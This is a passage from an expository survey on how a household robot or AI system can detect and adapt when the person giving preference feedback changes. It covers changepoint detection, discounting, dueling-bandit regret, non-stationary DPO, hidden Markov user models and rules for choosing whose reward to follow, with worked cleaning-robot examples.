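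The robot could also try to get more information from each answer. When people give feedback in sentences, a single remark can reveal a change. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested a tutor with two trained teaching styles, one that explains and one that asks questions. At an unannounced point in the lesson, a simulated student switched from wanting one style to wanting the other, and might then complain, "ask me a real question instead." After each student reply, a small classifier chose the style for the tutor's next turn. The student raised no objection in 76.7% of replies, compared with 79.2% for a version of the tutor given advance notice of the switch. When a language model compared whole lessons, it rated this tutor better than one that kept its original style throughout in just 55–56% of cases, with ties counted as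 half.

### A probability for every possible handover

After an alarm, the robot has to decide all at once whether to discard what it knows about Ana. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) avoids this by keeping a probability for every possible number of answers since the last change (the run length).

Before each answer, there is some chance H, called the hazard, that a new person has just taken over. Every existing run therefore either grows by one answer or ends. The method then weights each possibility by how well it predicted the answer that arrived:

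$$P(\text{run of } r+1)\;\propto\; P(\text{run of } r)\times(1-H)\times P(\text{answer}\mid\text{last } r\text{ answers})$$

$$P(\text{run of } 1)\;\propto\; H\times P(\text{answer}\mid\text{no earlier answers})$$

Finally, the robot rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. It predicts the next answer by averaging the predictions for each run length, weighted by that run length's probability.

Suppose H is 0.05, and any newcomer is equally likely to prefer quiet by 2 or quick by 2. The robot hears ten "quiet" answers and then several "quick" ones.

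| Answers so far | Same user throughout | New user began at the first "quick" | Current user prefers quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten "quiet" | 78% | – | 99.6% |
| … then one "quick" | 63% | 18% | 82% |
| … then two | 27% | 50% | 36% |
| … then three | 5% | 68% | 7% |

After ten "quiet" answers, the robot puts the probability that the user has not changed at only 78%, because a new user who also likes quiet would give the same answers. This uncertainty does no harm, since the robot is almost certain which mode the current user prefers.

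Two "quick" answers in a row are enough to switch the robot's mode, whereas the cumulative-sum test waited for a lead of four. The switch comes sooner partly because this method treats handovers as common, and partly because it requires only that quick be more likely than quiet. Ana will sometimes slip twice in a row (the chance for any given pair of answers is 1.4%), and the robot will then clean loudly for a while, but it still keeps all the earlier feedback. If the first "quick" was a slip and she says "quiet" next, the probability that the current user prefers quiet goes back up to 97%.

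The hazard can also depend on the run length. If Ana usually hands over after about twenty answers, H can start low and rise around that point.

The number of possible run lengths grows by one with every answer. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping the least likely ones once their combined probability falls below a threshold such as one in ten thousand, which keeps the average computation per answer roughly proportional to the length of a typical run. They tested the method on measurements from drilling a well, on stock returns and on the dates of coal-mining disasters. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) uses the same calculation in a learner that also chooses actions.

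Adams and MacKay assume that what holds after a change is independent of what held before. In the household, the robot therefore starts from scratch at each change of user, even when Ana comes back.

### Asking an old question again

Whether the robot can notice a handover depends on which questions it asks. Suppose it has often asked Ana about quiet versus quick, but never whether to start in the kitchen or the hall. It gives "kitchen" a probability of 50% whether Ana is still there or a stranger has taken over, so either answer scores ln(0.5/0.5) = 0. The robot could ask a hundred such questions, each on a new topic, and learn nothing about whether Ana had left.

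Repeating a question provides evidence of a change of user because the robot has a firm prediction of Ana's answer. If it expects "quiet" 88% of the time from her and 50% from a stranger, each of Ben's answers gives about 1.2 nats of evidence that the user has changed. The robot can then detect the change in about six answers, even without knowing what the new user is like.

Many learners avoid repeating questions. Active learning, or choosing the question expected to be most informative, favours topics on which the learner is still unsure. In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) simulated people who changed their preferences after 10, 20 or 30 comparisons. Before the change, active learning always predicted their choices better than random questions did. Afterward, the result depended on how many features of the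 options people cared about. With five features, the better of two active methods regained its lead within about 20 comparisons, even when the new preferences were unrelated to the old ones. With ten features and unrelated new preferences, both methods did no better than random questions, and sometimes did worse. Keswani and colleagues attribute this to the methods' dependence on earlier answers. The learner also kept fitting all the earlier answers, so the choice of questions may not be the only cause, but the result is a reason to mix some old questions in with the new ones.

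One changed answer to a repeated question is weak evidence that the user has changed. Keswani and colleagues cite a study in which people repeatedly chose which of two patients should get a kidney. On some of the repeated cases, participants departed from their usual choice 10–18% of the time, close to Ana's 12%.

Asking for feedback on the same item twice is sometimes of little use. A film service, for example, gains little by recommending a film that someone has just watched and rated. *Learning User Preferences in Non-Stationary Environments* (Huleihel, Pal and Shayevitz, 2021) compares users with one another instead. Its system shows the same new items to many users and groups those who rate them alike. It repeats this at random times with other items, and if someone is placed in a different group, it stops relying on that person's old group until the next restart. The method needs a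 large population of users, so a robot working alone in one house couldn't use it.

### When the same person's feedback changes

All of these methods assume that Ana's feedback stays the same while she is in charge, but it may change because people react to how the learner is currently behaving.

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), people trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal by the shortest route that avoided some green squares. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (reward). In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round, every dog took the same passable route, which avoided the green squares but was longer than necessary.

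People who had seen a bad dog gave the first step of that route 9.8 on average, while those who had seen a passable dog gave it −18.3 and those who had seen a good dog gave it −10.8. The task and the step were the same, but the sign of the feedback depended on whether the step was an improvement on what they had seen.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles the advantage function, which measures how much better an action is than the learner's current behaviour. This could cause a detector to raise false alarms. For example, Ana values a medium clean at 1.2, a quiet one at 2 and a quick one at 0. While the robot always cleans quickly, a medium clean is an improvement of 1.2, and she gives a thumbs up. Once the robot has learned to clean quietly, a medium clean is 0.8 worse than usual, and she gives a thumbs down. A detector that expects fixed ratings would then falsely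 signal a change of user. If the robot reset itself and went back to quick cleaning, her ratings would change again and could set off another false alarm.

Praise also tends to decline as a learner improves, as it did with Cobot, a software agent in a text-based virtual world. Tiredness could explain that decline, but not why the dog's trainers gave the same step both positive and negative feedback.

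COACH, the algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues propose, uses each piece of feedback to adjust the current behaviour rather than treating it as a measurement of a fixed reward. A detector could similarly predict Ana's rating relative to the robot's recent behaviour. Asking her to compare two modes side by side should also help. If she judges each mode by its value minus the value of the robot's current behaviour, the subtracted value is the same for both modes and cancels out.

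### Windows, discounting and restarts

A robot can also forget old answers continually, without deciding whether the user has changed. *Right Now, Wrong Then* traces the three usual ways of doing this to research on bandit problems.

A sliding window keeps only the most recent answers. If the window holds ten answers, all from Ana, and Ben takes over, his answers have about as much influence as hers after he has given five, no matter how long she gave feedback before him.

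Exponential discounting lets old answers fade gradually. Each new answer multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the weights add up to at most 10, so Ana's average lead settles at 7.6, the same as after ten undiscounted answers. Ben draws level when half of that total weight is his:

$$\gamma^{\,n}=\tfrac12, \qquad n=\frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1/0.9)}\approx 6.6$$

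The robot can also restart at fixed intervals, deleting all the feedback it has recorded. If it restarts every 20 answers and Ben arrives k answers after a restart, his feedback will carry as much weight as the earlier feedback after he gives about k answers, unless the next restart deletes the earlier feedback first, after 20 − k answers. Earlier feedback therefore outweighs his for at most about ten answers.

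In this example, all three do about as well as the detectors and don't need a model of the newcomer, but the designer has to choose how fast to forget. At γ = 0.95, Ben has to give about 14 answers before the robot changes mode. At γ = 0.5, he has to give about one, but the latest answer outweighs all the earlier ones together, so every mistaken answer changes the robot's mode.

Discounting also weakens answers on topics that haven't come up lately. At γ = 0.9, an answer loses 99% of its weight after 44 more answers. If Ana once told the robot to avoid the vase in the hall and the later questions are all about how quiet and quick to be, her instruction gradually loses its weight even though she never left the room. To prevent this, the system would have to discount each topic separately or treat some instructions as permanent.

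### What a learner can guarantee while preferences change

Research on dueling bandits asks how much any such method must lose. In each round, the learner picks two options, and a person says which they prefer. The learner's regret measures how far both options fall short of the current best one. Write δ(a, b) for the probability that the person prefers a to b, minus one half. If the learner shows options a and b, its total regret adds up the following amount over all T rounds, where "best" is the best option in that round:

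$$\text{regret in one round}=\tfrac12\,\delta(\text{best},a)+\tfrac12\,\delta(\text{best},b)$$

While Ana is in charge, δ(quiet, quick) is 0.38. Showing her quick twice incurs a regret of 0.38, and comparing quiet with quick incurs 0.19. Showing her quiet twice incurs no regret, but the robot learns nothing from it.

Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best option in each round, which can change during the session. Static regret, the older measure, compares the learner with one fixed option for the whole session. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) shows why static regret is too lenient. If Ana is in charge for 100 rounds and Ben for the next 100, a robot that always chooses the quiet option has a dynamic regret of 38 but no static regret, because neither fixed option would have done better overall.

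*Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gupta, 2021) gave the first bounds for this problem. With K options and S changes over T rounds, regret grows no faster than √(SKT), apart from logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can improve on that rate. Their algorithm keeps a weight for every option and raises the weights of those that win. In every round it also gives each option a small share of the total weight, so that no option falls too far behind to recover. The single-user robot had no such protection when its odds reached four million to one. But the algorithm must be given S in advance. Otherwise the bound is S√(KT), about three times as large when S is 10.

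Kleine Buening and Saha removed the need to know the number of changes, and they count a change only when a different option becomes the best. Their algorithm discards an option once another has clearly beaten it over some period. It retries discarded options at random times, because one of them may have become the best since it was discarded. These retries serve the same purpose as repeating an old question. When no good option is left, the algorithm starts over.

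Some changes in the best option are too brief to matter. An option has significant regret if its total shortfall over some interval of n + 1 rounds is at least √(Kn). A significant shift occurs once every option has had significant regret at some point since the previous shift. With the two cleaning modes, Ben has to be in charge for about 13 rounds before his arrival counts as a significant shift. It doesn't count if he leaves after five answers, and neither does the arrival of someone who prefers quiet by a margin of 1.

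Ideally, regret would depend only on the number of significant shifts. Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, proved that this is possible if people's preferences satisfy two conditions in every round. If someone ranks A above B and B above C, then δ(A, C) must be at least as large as both δ(A, B) and δ(B, C), and no larger than their sum.

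Without these conditions, a learner can fail even when there are no significant shifts. Suk and Agarwal construct a case with three options, A, B and C. A coin toss in each round decides whether A or C is best, and B is always nearly tied with the best. Always choosing B would be safe. But the coin tosses make every comparison 50/50, so no learner can tell which option is safe, and every learner's worst-case regret is at least T/8.

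The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions. For Ana, quiet beats medium by 0.19, medium beats quick by 0.27, and quiet beats quick by 0.38, which lies between the larger of the first two margins (0.27) and their sum (0.46). The model rules out the failure, which requires one option to nearly tie with a second, and the second with a third, while the first is certain to beat the third.

These guarantees are useful for long stretches with few changes of user. If S stays fixed while T grows, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. If a household changes user every 20 answers, S grows in proportion to T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, √(SKT) is then 0.32 per round, hardly less than the regret from showing the wrong mode every time.

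### Discounting old comparisons when training a language model

*Right Now, Wrong Then* applies discounting to the training of language models. It starts from direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. DPO treats a response as having a high reward if training has made the model more likely to produce it. The non-stationary version, NS-DPO, also records the time of each comparison and gives older ones less weight. If a person preferred response a to response a′ at time t, and the present is time T, the method minimises

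$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\ln\sigma\big(\hat r(a_i)-\hat r(a_i')\big)$$

where r̂ is the implied reward and σ the logistic curve. As γ approaches 1, this becomes ordinary DPO. At γ = 0.95, a comparison from 50 steps ago has about 8% of the weight of a current one.

When preferences change, the trained model's regret provably shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons. The proof assumes a simplified class of models and a known limit on how far preferences can move. Standard methods for fixed preferences achieve n^(−1/2). Halving the regret therefore takes 16 times as much data when preferences change, compared with four times when they are fixed.

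In a synthetic test, preferences stayed constant for the first third of the period, rotated gradually during the second and then stayed at their new values. NS-DPO and a sliding window both learned the final preferences, but ordinary DPO didn't. NS-DPO needed fewer training steps than the sliding window, even when the window covered exactly the final third. Its final accuracy was stable for any discount factor γ from 0.5 to 0.9.

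The researchers then trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a small language model from 2023, on 10,000 comparisons spread over 100 time steps. One reward model supplied the preferences before a sudden change at step 51, 66 or 81, and another supplied them afterward. NS-DPO's advantage was larger when the change came later and when the two reward models disagreed on more of the comparisons. In these and similar tests, it predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than the standard methods. Ordinary DPO matched NS-DPO when the reward models disagreed on at most 70% of the comparisons and when preferences never changed.

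In another test, the preferences shifted gradually from American answers on global issues to German, Japanese or Brazilian ones. NS-DPO predicted over 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% for the standard methods. Adding the time step to the prompt so that the model could learn the drift made no meaningful difference.

In one set of experiments, the researchers calculated γ from the true time of the change, which the designer of a household robot wouldn't know. The data also suited discounting because preferences changed once and never changed back, so forgetting the old ones did no harm.

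### When Ana comes back

In the household, preferences return to earlier values. Suppose that Ana and Ben alternate in turns of 20 answers. With γ = 0.9, whoever has just taken over needs five or six answers to outweigh the other. A robot that resets after each cumulative-sum alarm needs about five. Either way, the robot serves the wrong person for roughly a quarter of every turn, and this delay does not shrink over repeated evenings.

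The example also makes these methods look better than they would in practice, because Ana has only one preference to teach again. In practice, she might have told the robot which rooms to do first, when to stay out of the bedroom and what not to touch. With a window, a discount or a restart, the robot loses all of that while Ben is in charge. It then has to ask her again, unless it has kept its old estimate of her preferences and recognises her when she returns.

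## Treating the current user as a hidden state

The robot could store separate reward functions for Ana and Ben and work out from the answers which one applies. Ana then wouldn't have to teach it again after each of Ben's turns. Let z_t be the person who gives answer t. The robot never observes z_t directly, so z_t is a hidden user state.

The standard tool for this is the hidden Markov model. *Detecting Changes in User Preferences using Hidden Markov Models* (2018) defines it by three sets of probabilities: where the hidden state starts, how it moves from one step to the next, and what the learner observes in each state. In the household, these are the chance that each person starts the session, the chance of a handover between one answer and the next (say 5%), and the Bradley–Terry probabilities, by which Ana answers "quick" 12% of the time and Ben 88%. "Markov" refers to the assumption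 that the chance of a handover depends only on who is answering now, not on how long they have been answering.

### Predict, then reweight

The robot's belief is a probability for each user. Before each answer, it allows for a possible handover, where Λ_ij is the probability that user j follows user i:

$$P(z_t=j\mid\text{earlier answers})=\sum_i P(z_{t-1}=i\mid\text{earlier answers})\,\Lambda_{ij}$$

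When the answer arrives, the robot multiplies each probability by the chance that this user would have given it, then rescales:

$$P(z_t=j\mid\text{answers so far})\;\propto\;P(z_t=j\mid\text{earlier answers})\times P(\text{answer}_t\mid r_j)$$

Suppose the robot is 99% sure that Ana is answering. The prediction step lowers this to 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05, or 94.1%. If the answer is "quick", the second step gives

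$$\frac{0.941\times0.12}{0.941\times0.12+0.059\times0.88}=0.68$$

Two more "quick" answers continue the fall.

| Answer | Belief in Ana after predicting | Belief in Ana after reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| First "quick" | 94% | 68% |
| Second "quick" | 67% | 21% |
| Third "quick" | 24% | 4% |

If the second answer had been "quiet", the belief in Ana would have gone back up to 94%.

The robot's belief that Ana is the current user starts at 99% and never rises above 99.2%, even after a thousand "quiet" answers in a row, because she may have left just before the latest answer. The single-user robot's odds had reached four million to one after ten of her answers.

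Starting from that ceiling, it takes an average of 2.4 answers from Ben for the robot to rate him the more likely user. Ana's own mistakes cause the same switch about once every 73 answers. A cumulative-sum test that reacts as fast raises false alarms about as often, so the hidden Markov model isn't really better at detecting a change of user. Its advantage is that after a false alarm, the robot does a loud clean or two but keeps everything it has learned about Ana. When she does come back, a couple of "quiet" answers also restore her other instructions.

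Later answers can also change the robot's estimate of who gave earlier ones. At the first "quick", it estimated a 68% probability that Ana had given that answer. After the third, running the same calculation backwards as well as forwards lowers that probability to 14%. If the robot had updated Ana's reward function immediately, it would have credited her with an answer that was probably Ben's, so it makes sense to wait a few answers before updating either user's reward function.

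### Learning the reward functions at the same time

So far the robot has had both reward functions from the start. If it has neither, it can learn them by expectation–maximization. The robot begins with a guess at the two reward functions and the handover rate. In the expectation step, it computes the probability that each user gave each answer, using the answers before and after that one. For a hidden Markov model, this step is part of the Baum–Welch algorithm, from the 1960s. In the maximization step, the robot refits each reward function to all the answers, weighted by those probabilities. It repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

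For example, suppose the weights for the first user add up to 13.2 "quiet" answers and 1.8 "quick" ones. The refitted difference for this user is ln(13.2/1.8), or about 2 in favour of quiet. If the expected number of handovers after those 15 answers is 0.75, the new estimate of the handover rate is 0.75/15, or 5%.

Each round fits the answers at least as well as the one before, but the process can stop at a poor solution. If both users start with the same reward function and are equally likely to be present, every answer gets a weight of one half for each user. Both refits then return the reward function that fits all the answers pooled together, and so does every later round. The usual remedy is to run the procedure from several random starts.

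In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2014), Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues had 18 people place screws for a robot to drill. Each person first swapped roles with the robot to show it how they wanted the drilling done. A clustering algorithm, run from 20 starting points for each number of groups considered, assigned each demonstration entirely to its most likely group. It found two types of people. "Safe" people wanted all the screws in place before any drilling, and "efficient" people wanted each screw drilled straight away. These assignments matched an expert's labels 96.5% of the time. The robot then learned one reward function per type and matched each new person to a type after three demonstrations. The type stayed fixed from then on, so the robot could not detect a handover to another user.

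A stored record can also include how a person teaches. Losey and O'Malley (2019), in *Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated people who taught a robot to sort screws by pointing at a short one. Some pointed at a screw close to the cut-off length, and others pointed at any short screw. A robot that inferred both the person's habit and the cut-off made fewer mistakes than one that assumed the same habit for everyone. Losey and O'Malley assume each user's habit stays constant but note that a transition model could handle changes.

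### Reward functions learned in advance

A household gives few answers, but a company with many customers can learn typical reward functions beforehand. The system then only has to infer which one applies. Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2020), in *Latent Bandits Revisited*, studied this as a bandit problem in which the hidden state never changes. If the stored models are correct, the regret over n rounds grows no faster than

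$$\sqrt{|S|\,n\ln n}$$

up to a constant, where |S| is the number of hidden states. In an ordinary bandit problem, the number of actions takes the place of |S|. A film service with thousands of films and five types of viewer can therefore learn much faster. But if the stored models' predictions can be wrong by ε, the bound gains a term of 2εn, so a bad model can keep costing reward in every round.

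*Non-Stationary Latent Bandits* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2020) lets the hidden state change between rounds. The learner updates its belief by the same two steps as the cleaning robot, then chooses an action by Thompson sampling. It draws one hidden state at random according to its belief and takes the best action for that state. A robot that assigns a 68% probability to Ana being the current user would clean quietly 68% of the time and quickly 32%. Some randomness is useful in a bandit problem because the learner gets feedback only on the actions it tries.

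A second version of the algorithm allows for errors in the stored models. It keeps many guesses, each with its own history of hidden states and its own reward estimates, and gives more weight to those that predict well. This gradually adapts the typical reward functions to the actual users.

The guarantee for correct models is that regret grows no faster than

$$n^{2/3}\sqrt{|S|\,L\ln n}, \qquad L=1+pn$$

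where p is the largest chance of leaving any hidden state, so L is a limit on the expected number of turns. It is only informative if changes are rare. With p fixed at 5%, L grows in proportion to n, and the bound grows faster than n itself, which is worse than what a learner could lose by choosing wrongly every time. Hong and colleagues call their analysis conservative, and methods that restart after detecting a change have tighter bounds.

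In a 2,000-round simulation with five actions and five hidden states, the state changed every 200 rounds. Methods that restarted when they detected a change had to relearn the rewards each time, and they had much higher regret than Thompson sampling with the correct models.

The second experiment is closer to a shared account. It used 100 "superusers" built from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. Each superuser combined five real raters with different tastes and switched between them about every 400 rounds. In each round, the system recommended one of 20 films. It had learned models of five typical viewers from half of the ratings, and the other half determined how the superuser responded. Both versions of Thompson sampling earned clearly more reward than the alternatives, especially early on. One of the alternatives used the same stored models, so the models can't explain the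 whole advantage. The version that kept refining its models did better in the long run than the other version.

Ana and Ben would be harder to follow than the raters in each superuser. Those raters were chosen from separate clusters of taste, while people who live together may have more similar tastes. The system also knew that there were five hidden states, and each turn was about twenty times as long as Ana's.

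### One agent with several goals

Two more recent methods learn the reward functions and the switching together, without stored models. Their experiments use a single agent that switches between goals, such as a mouse that is thirsty and then tired. This is mathematically the same problem as Ana handing over to Ben, so the experiments test the learning method, but not whether it can tell several people apart.

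*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues, 2023) introduced hierarchical inverse Q-learning, which infers rewards from an agent's actions instead of from answers to questions. Because an action can be worthwhile for what it leads to, the method uses Q-values, which give the total future reward expected after each action. The method assumes that at each step the agent follows one of K reward functions, selected by a Markov chain, and chooses actions with probability proportional to the exponential of their Q-values. It fits this model by expectation–maximization, using Baum–Welch for the expectation step. If the rules of the environment are known, the maximization step solves a set of linear equations for each reward function.

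Hierarchical inverse Q-learning was compared mainly with dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, which treats the reward as a mixture of goals whose weights change smoothly. In a simulated 5 × 5 grid, an agent set out for a destination but could give up and go home, often after running into a barrier. With 1,024 recorded journeys, hierarchical inverse Q-learning predicted the agent's moves better and closely tracked the probability that it had given up. Dynamic inverse reinforcement learning, at its best setting, recovered the original goal more accurately (an error of 2.97 against 5.58) but recovered the second one poorly. The simulated agent switched goals abruptly, which suited hierarchical inverse Q-learning.

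Zhu and colleagues then used recordings of 20 mice, half of them short of water, in a dark maze with 127 possible positions and one water port. The new method predicted held-out moves better than the older one in both groups. For the thirsty mice, it found one reward function that led to the water and another that led back to the entrance, and a switch from the first to the second was more likely than the reverse.

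In a third dataset, nine mice chose between two spouts, and the water moved to the other spout once a mouse was choosing well. The researchers compared different numbers of reward functions using the Bayesian information criterion, which weighs fit against the number of parameters. Two and three both looked reasonable, and they chose three because it was easier to interpret biologically. The mice picked the correct spout 86% of the time in one of the three states, and 64% and 56% in the other two.

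*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hausladen, Engel and Schubert, 2026) applied the method to 50,390 decisions by 2,938 people in public goods games, in which each player decides how much to pay into a shared pot. The model's hidden states were two intentions, to cooperate and to defect. The researchers classed 21.4% of players as "Switchers", who had a 39–48% chance of changing intention from one round to the next. Switchers made up 41% of players in seven-round games and 0% in thirty-round games.

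Hausladen and colleagues interpret this as a distinct way of playing, but a player who tossed a coin each round would produce a similar record, because a switching rate of 50% resets the belief to even odds before every decision. A household robot whose model has two hidden users could likewise mistake one erratic person for two people who keep switching. An estimated handover rate close to one half would be a warning sign of this error.

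A Markov chain also has no memory of how long a state has lasted, although a mouse gets more tired over time and Ana may tend to hand over after about twenty answers. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) makes the chance of a change depend on the person's previous mode, such as calm or rushed driving, and on what they have just experienced. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, or PRISM, go further and replace the Markov chain with a small recurrent neural network. The network reads the sequence so far and gives each reward function k a weight f_k. The probability that reward function k produced action a_t in situation s_t is then

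$$P(z_t=k)=\frac{f_k\,\pi_k(a_t\mid s_t)}{\sum_j f_j\,\pi_j(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where π_k gives the probability of each action under reward function k. This is the reweighting step again, with the network's output in place of the prediction. Sheng and colleagues proved that the reward functions can then be refitted separately without any approximation. The expectation step also takes time proportional to K, compared with K² for a Markov chain.

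The first test of PRISM used a grid where every barrier made the agent more likely to give up, which violated the Markov assumption. PRISM's errors for the two goals were 2.40 and 5.60, compared with 2.51 and 6.12 for hierarchical inverse Q-learning. The gap for the first goal (0.11) is smaller than the variation between runs, and the gap for the second (0.52) is only slightly larger. A method with only one reward function had the lowest error for the first goal (2.06) but the highest for the second (6.74).

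On 238 recordings of thirsty mice in the maze, PRISM with three reward functions had an average log-likelihood of −0.65 per move, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL, a rival model that uses a fixed number of past steps. This means PRISM gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of 52%, compared with 48% for SWIRL and 42% for PRISM with a single reward function. These scores may overstate PRISM's accuracy. Its network receives each move as input before it sets the weights for that step, so the weights can depend on the move the model is meant to predict.

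The last test used BridgeData V2, which contains recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. Without any labels, PRISM divided the recordings into phases of approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and idling.

PRISM needs complete recordings, so in its current form a robot can't use it to detect that Ben has taken over as it happens. Sheng and colleagues tried a variant that could in principle run live. It predicted about as well, but its reward functions were harder to interpret. A household robot might still use the offline version overnight to sort the day's answers by user.

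### When the number of users is unknown

On the robot-arm recordings, PRISM's score kept improving as the researchers added reward functions, up to six, the most they tried. They reported four because the extra ones split the recordings into fragments with no clear meaning.

One alternative to fixing the number of users by hand is to let it grow as the data require, but with a bias towards existing users. Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a rule known as the Chinese restaurant process, after customers who tend to join busy tables. If M − 1 demonstrations already have an owner, and M_k of them belong to user k, the prior probabilities for the next demonstration are

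$$P(\text{user }k)=\frac{M_k}{M-1+\alpha}, \qquad P(\text{someone new})=\frac{\alpha}{M-1+\alpha}$$

The number α controls how readily the learner adds users.

Suppose the robot has recorded six sessions from Ana and four from Ben, and α is 1. The probability that the next user is a newcomer is then 1/11, or 9%. Both residents prefer, by 2 units, that the robot start in the kitchen, and the robot assumes that a newcomer is equally likely to have either preference on each question. The person in charge answers "quiet" and then asks for the hall first. Together, these answers raise the probability of a newcomer to 27%. If the person asks for the hall first a second and third time, the probability rises to 71% and then 95%.

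Bighashdel and colleagues tested the approach on simulated grids with between one and six true reward functions. Versions that assumed a fixed two or five reward functions did worse when that assumption was wrong, while the adaptive versions were less sensitive to the true number. The designer still has to choose α. In a test with three true reward functions, values between 0.5 and 1 worked best, and higher values produced too many reward functions and worse imitation.

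Their method assigns each demonstration to a single reward function, so it would miss a change of user within a session. Zhu and colleagues explain that models that apply similar priors within a sequence tend to create redundant states and switch rapidly between them. A "sticky" version from 2014 favours staying in the same state but takes a lot of computation.

Once the robot has detected a newcomer, it needs a reward function for them. The drilling robot would have to treat any new person as either "safe" or "efficient". *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses low-rank reward modelling, which gives each person their own weights on a few shared reward functions, much like the shared features and personal weights of Barreto and colleagues. The robot can then represent a newcomer with a new combination of preferences, as long as some mixture of the shared functions comes close to what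 they want.

A guest who gives the same answers as Ana is harder to notice. The robot would clean in the right mode, but it would also apply the rest of Ana's record to someone with different wishes.

Other evidence can also help identify the current user. *Online Guest Detection in a Smart Home* (2020) uses a hidden Markov model to detect guests from household sensors, and includes the state of the entrance in the model. For the cleaning robot, the sound of the front door might raise the chance of a handover from 5% to 50%. One "quick" would then lower its belief that Ana is the user from 99% to 12%, instead of 68%. The request may also help. In *MiCRo* (2025), a mixture model for language-model preferences, the weight of each group's reward function depends on the prompt. Similarly, a request to clean the study might make Ana more likely before the user has answered any questions.

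### Acting and asking while unsure

The robot often has to clean before it is sure who is in charge. The simplest rule is to choose the mode with the highest expected reward. The medium mode is worth 1.2 to both Ana and Ben, so it can be the best choice when the robot is very unsure.

| Belief in Ana | Quiet | Quick | Medium | Gain from knowing who it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.98 | 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
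| 68% | 1.37 | 0.63 | 1.2 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| 21% | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.2 | 0.42 |
| 4% | 0.08 | 1.92 | 1.2 | 0.08 |

Medium is the best mode when the probability that Ana is the current user is between 40% and 60%. Thompson sampling would never choose it, because it is neither user's favourite. When the probability is 68%, Thompson sampling earns an average reward of 1.13, compared with 1.37 for always choosing quiet. The household robot receives answers whichever mode it uses, so there is little reason to accept the lower reward.

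The robot could also wait for more evidence. Nikolaidis and colleagues demonstrated this with a robot that held a large box while a worker refinished two of its sides. The robot didn't know which side the worker wanted to do first, so it stayed still when the worker started moving to the right. The worker then moved to the left, and once the robot was sure enough, it turned the box to present that side.

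If waiting isn't practical, the robot can ask who is in charge. The last column of the table gives the most that a reliable reply could add to the next clean. If an interruption subtracts 0.5 units, the robot should ask at 68% but not at 21%. Asking "quiet or quick?" again would add only about 0.39 at 68%, because one answer in eight is a mistake. Knowing who is there would also improve later cleans, which these figures leave out, but the person's ordinary answers would soon reveal much of this.

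*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) studies when a robot should stop asking about a fixed reward function. The robot chooses questions by how much information they should provide, which also favours questions people find easy to answer, and stops when the information from another question wouldn't justify asking it. In simulations, this rule came close to the best possible stopping point.

With a hidden user, the robot can't stop asking for good, because its belief fades when no answers arrive. If it starts 99% sure of Ana and hears nothing, its belief after k cleans is

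$$0.5+0.49\times0.9^{k}$$

After seven silent cleans, this has dropped to 73%, and knowing who is in charge is worth 0.53 units. The robot should then ask, even though nothing has happened to suggest that Ana has left.

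## Whose reward to pursue after a change of user

Even if the robot recognises everyone perfectly and has learned exactly what each person wants, it still has to choose between its quiet, medium and quick modes. Suppose Ana values quiet mode 2 more than quick mode, and has gone to the study next door, where she can hear the robot. A visitor now has the controls and values quick mode 1 more than quiet mode. The medium mode is worth 1.2 to Ana and 0.6 to the visitor.

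### Four rules for one handover

| Rule | Mode chosen | Ana's reward | Visitor's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the current speaker | Quick | 0 | 1 |
| Maximise the sum, with equal weights | Quiet | 2 | 0 |
| Follow the owner, Ana | Quiet | 2 | 0 |
| Follow the speaker, but cost Ana at most 1 | Medium | 1.2 | 0.6 |

Following the current speaker makes sense when the result affects nobody else. If Ana were out for the day, the visitor could have the quick mode without making her worse off. With Ana next door, the visitor gains 1 and Ana loses 2. The rule also gives people a reason to compete to speak last.

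A weighted sum includes everyone the cleaning affects, whether or not they are in the room. Quiet scores highest when Ana has more than 43% of the total weight, medium when she has between 25% and 43%, and quick when she has less.

Under the owner rule, the owner's wishes prevail however strongly other people feel. If the visitor preferred quick by 5, the equally weighted sum would switch to quick, but the owner rule would not. An order of authority is less rigid, because the visitor can decide anything that Ana has no opinion about. *COMMET* (2025), a system for household robots, covers commands from someone other than the robot's user in the middle of a task. A language model predicts from five earlier cases how the user would want the robot to respond, which in effect makes the user the owner.

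The last rule lets the visitor choose among the modes that lower Ana's reward by no more than a set amount. A limit of 1 rules out quick but not medium. A limit of 0.5 leaves only quiet, and a limit of 2 allows every mode, so the rule can come close to either the owner rule or the speaker rule. Limits for different people can also conflict. Ben prefers quick by 2, and medium lowers his reward and Ana's by 0.8 each. If the robot has to keep both of them within a limit of 0.5, no mode is left.

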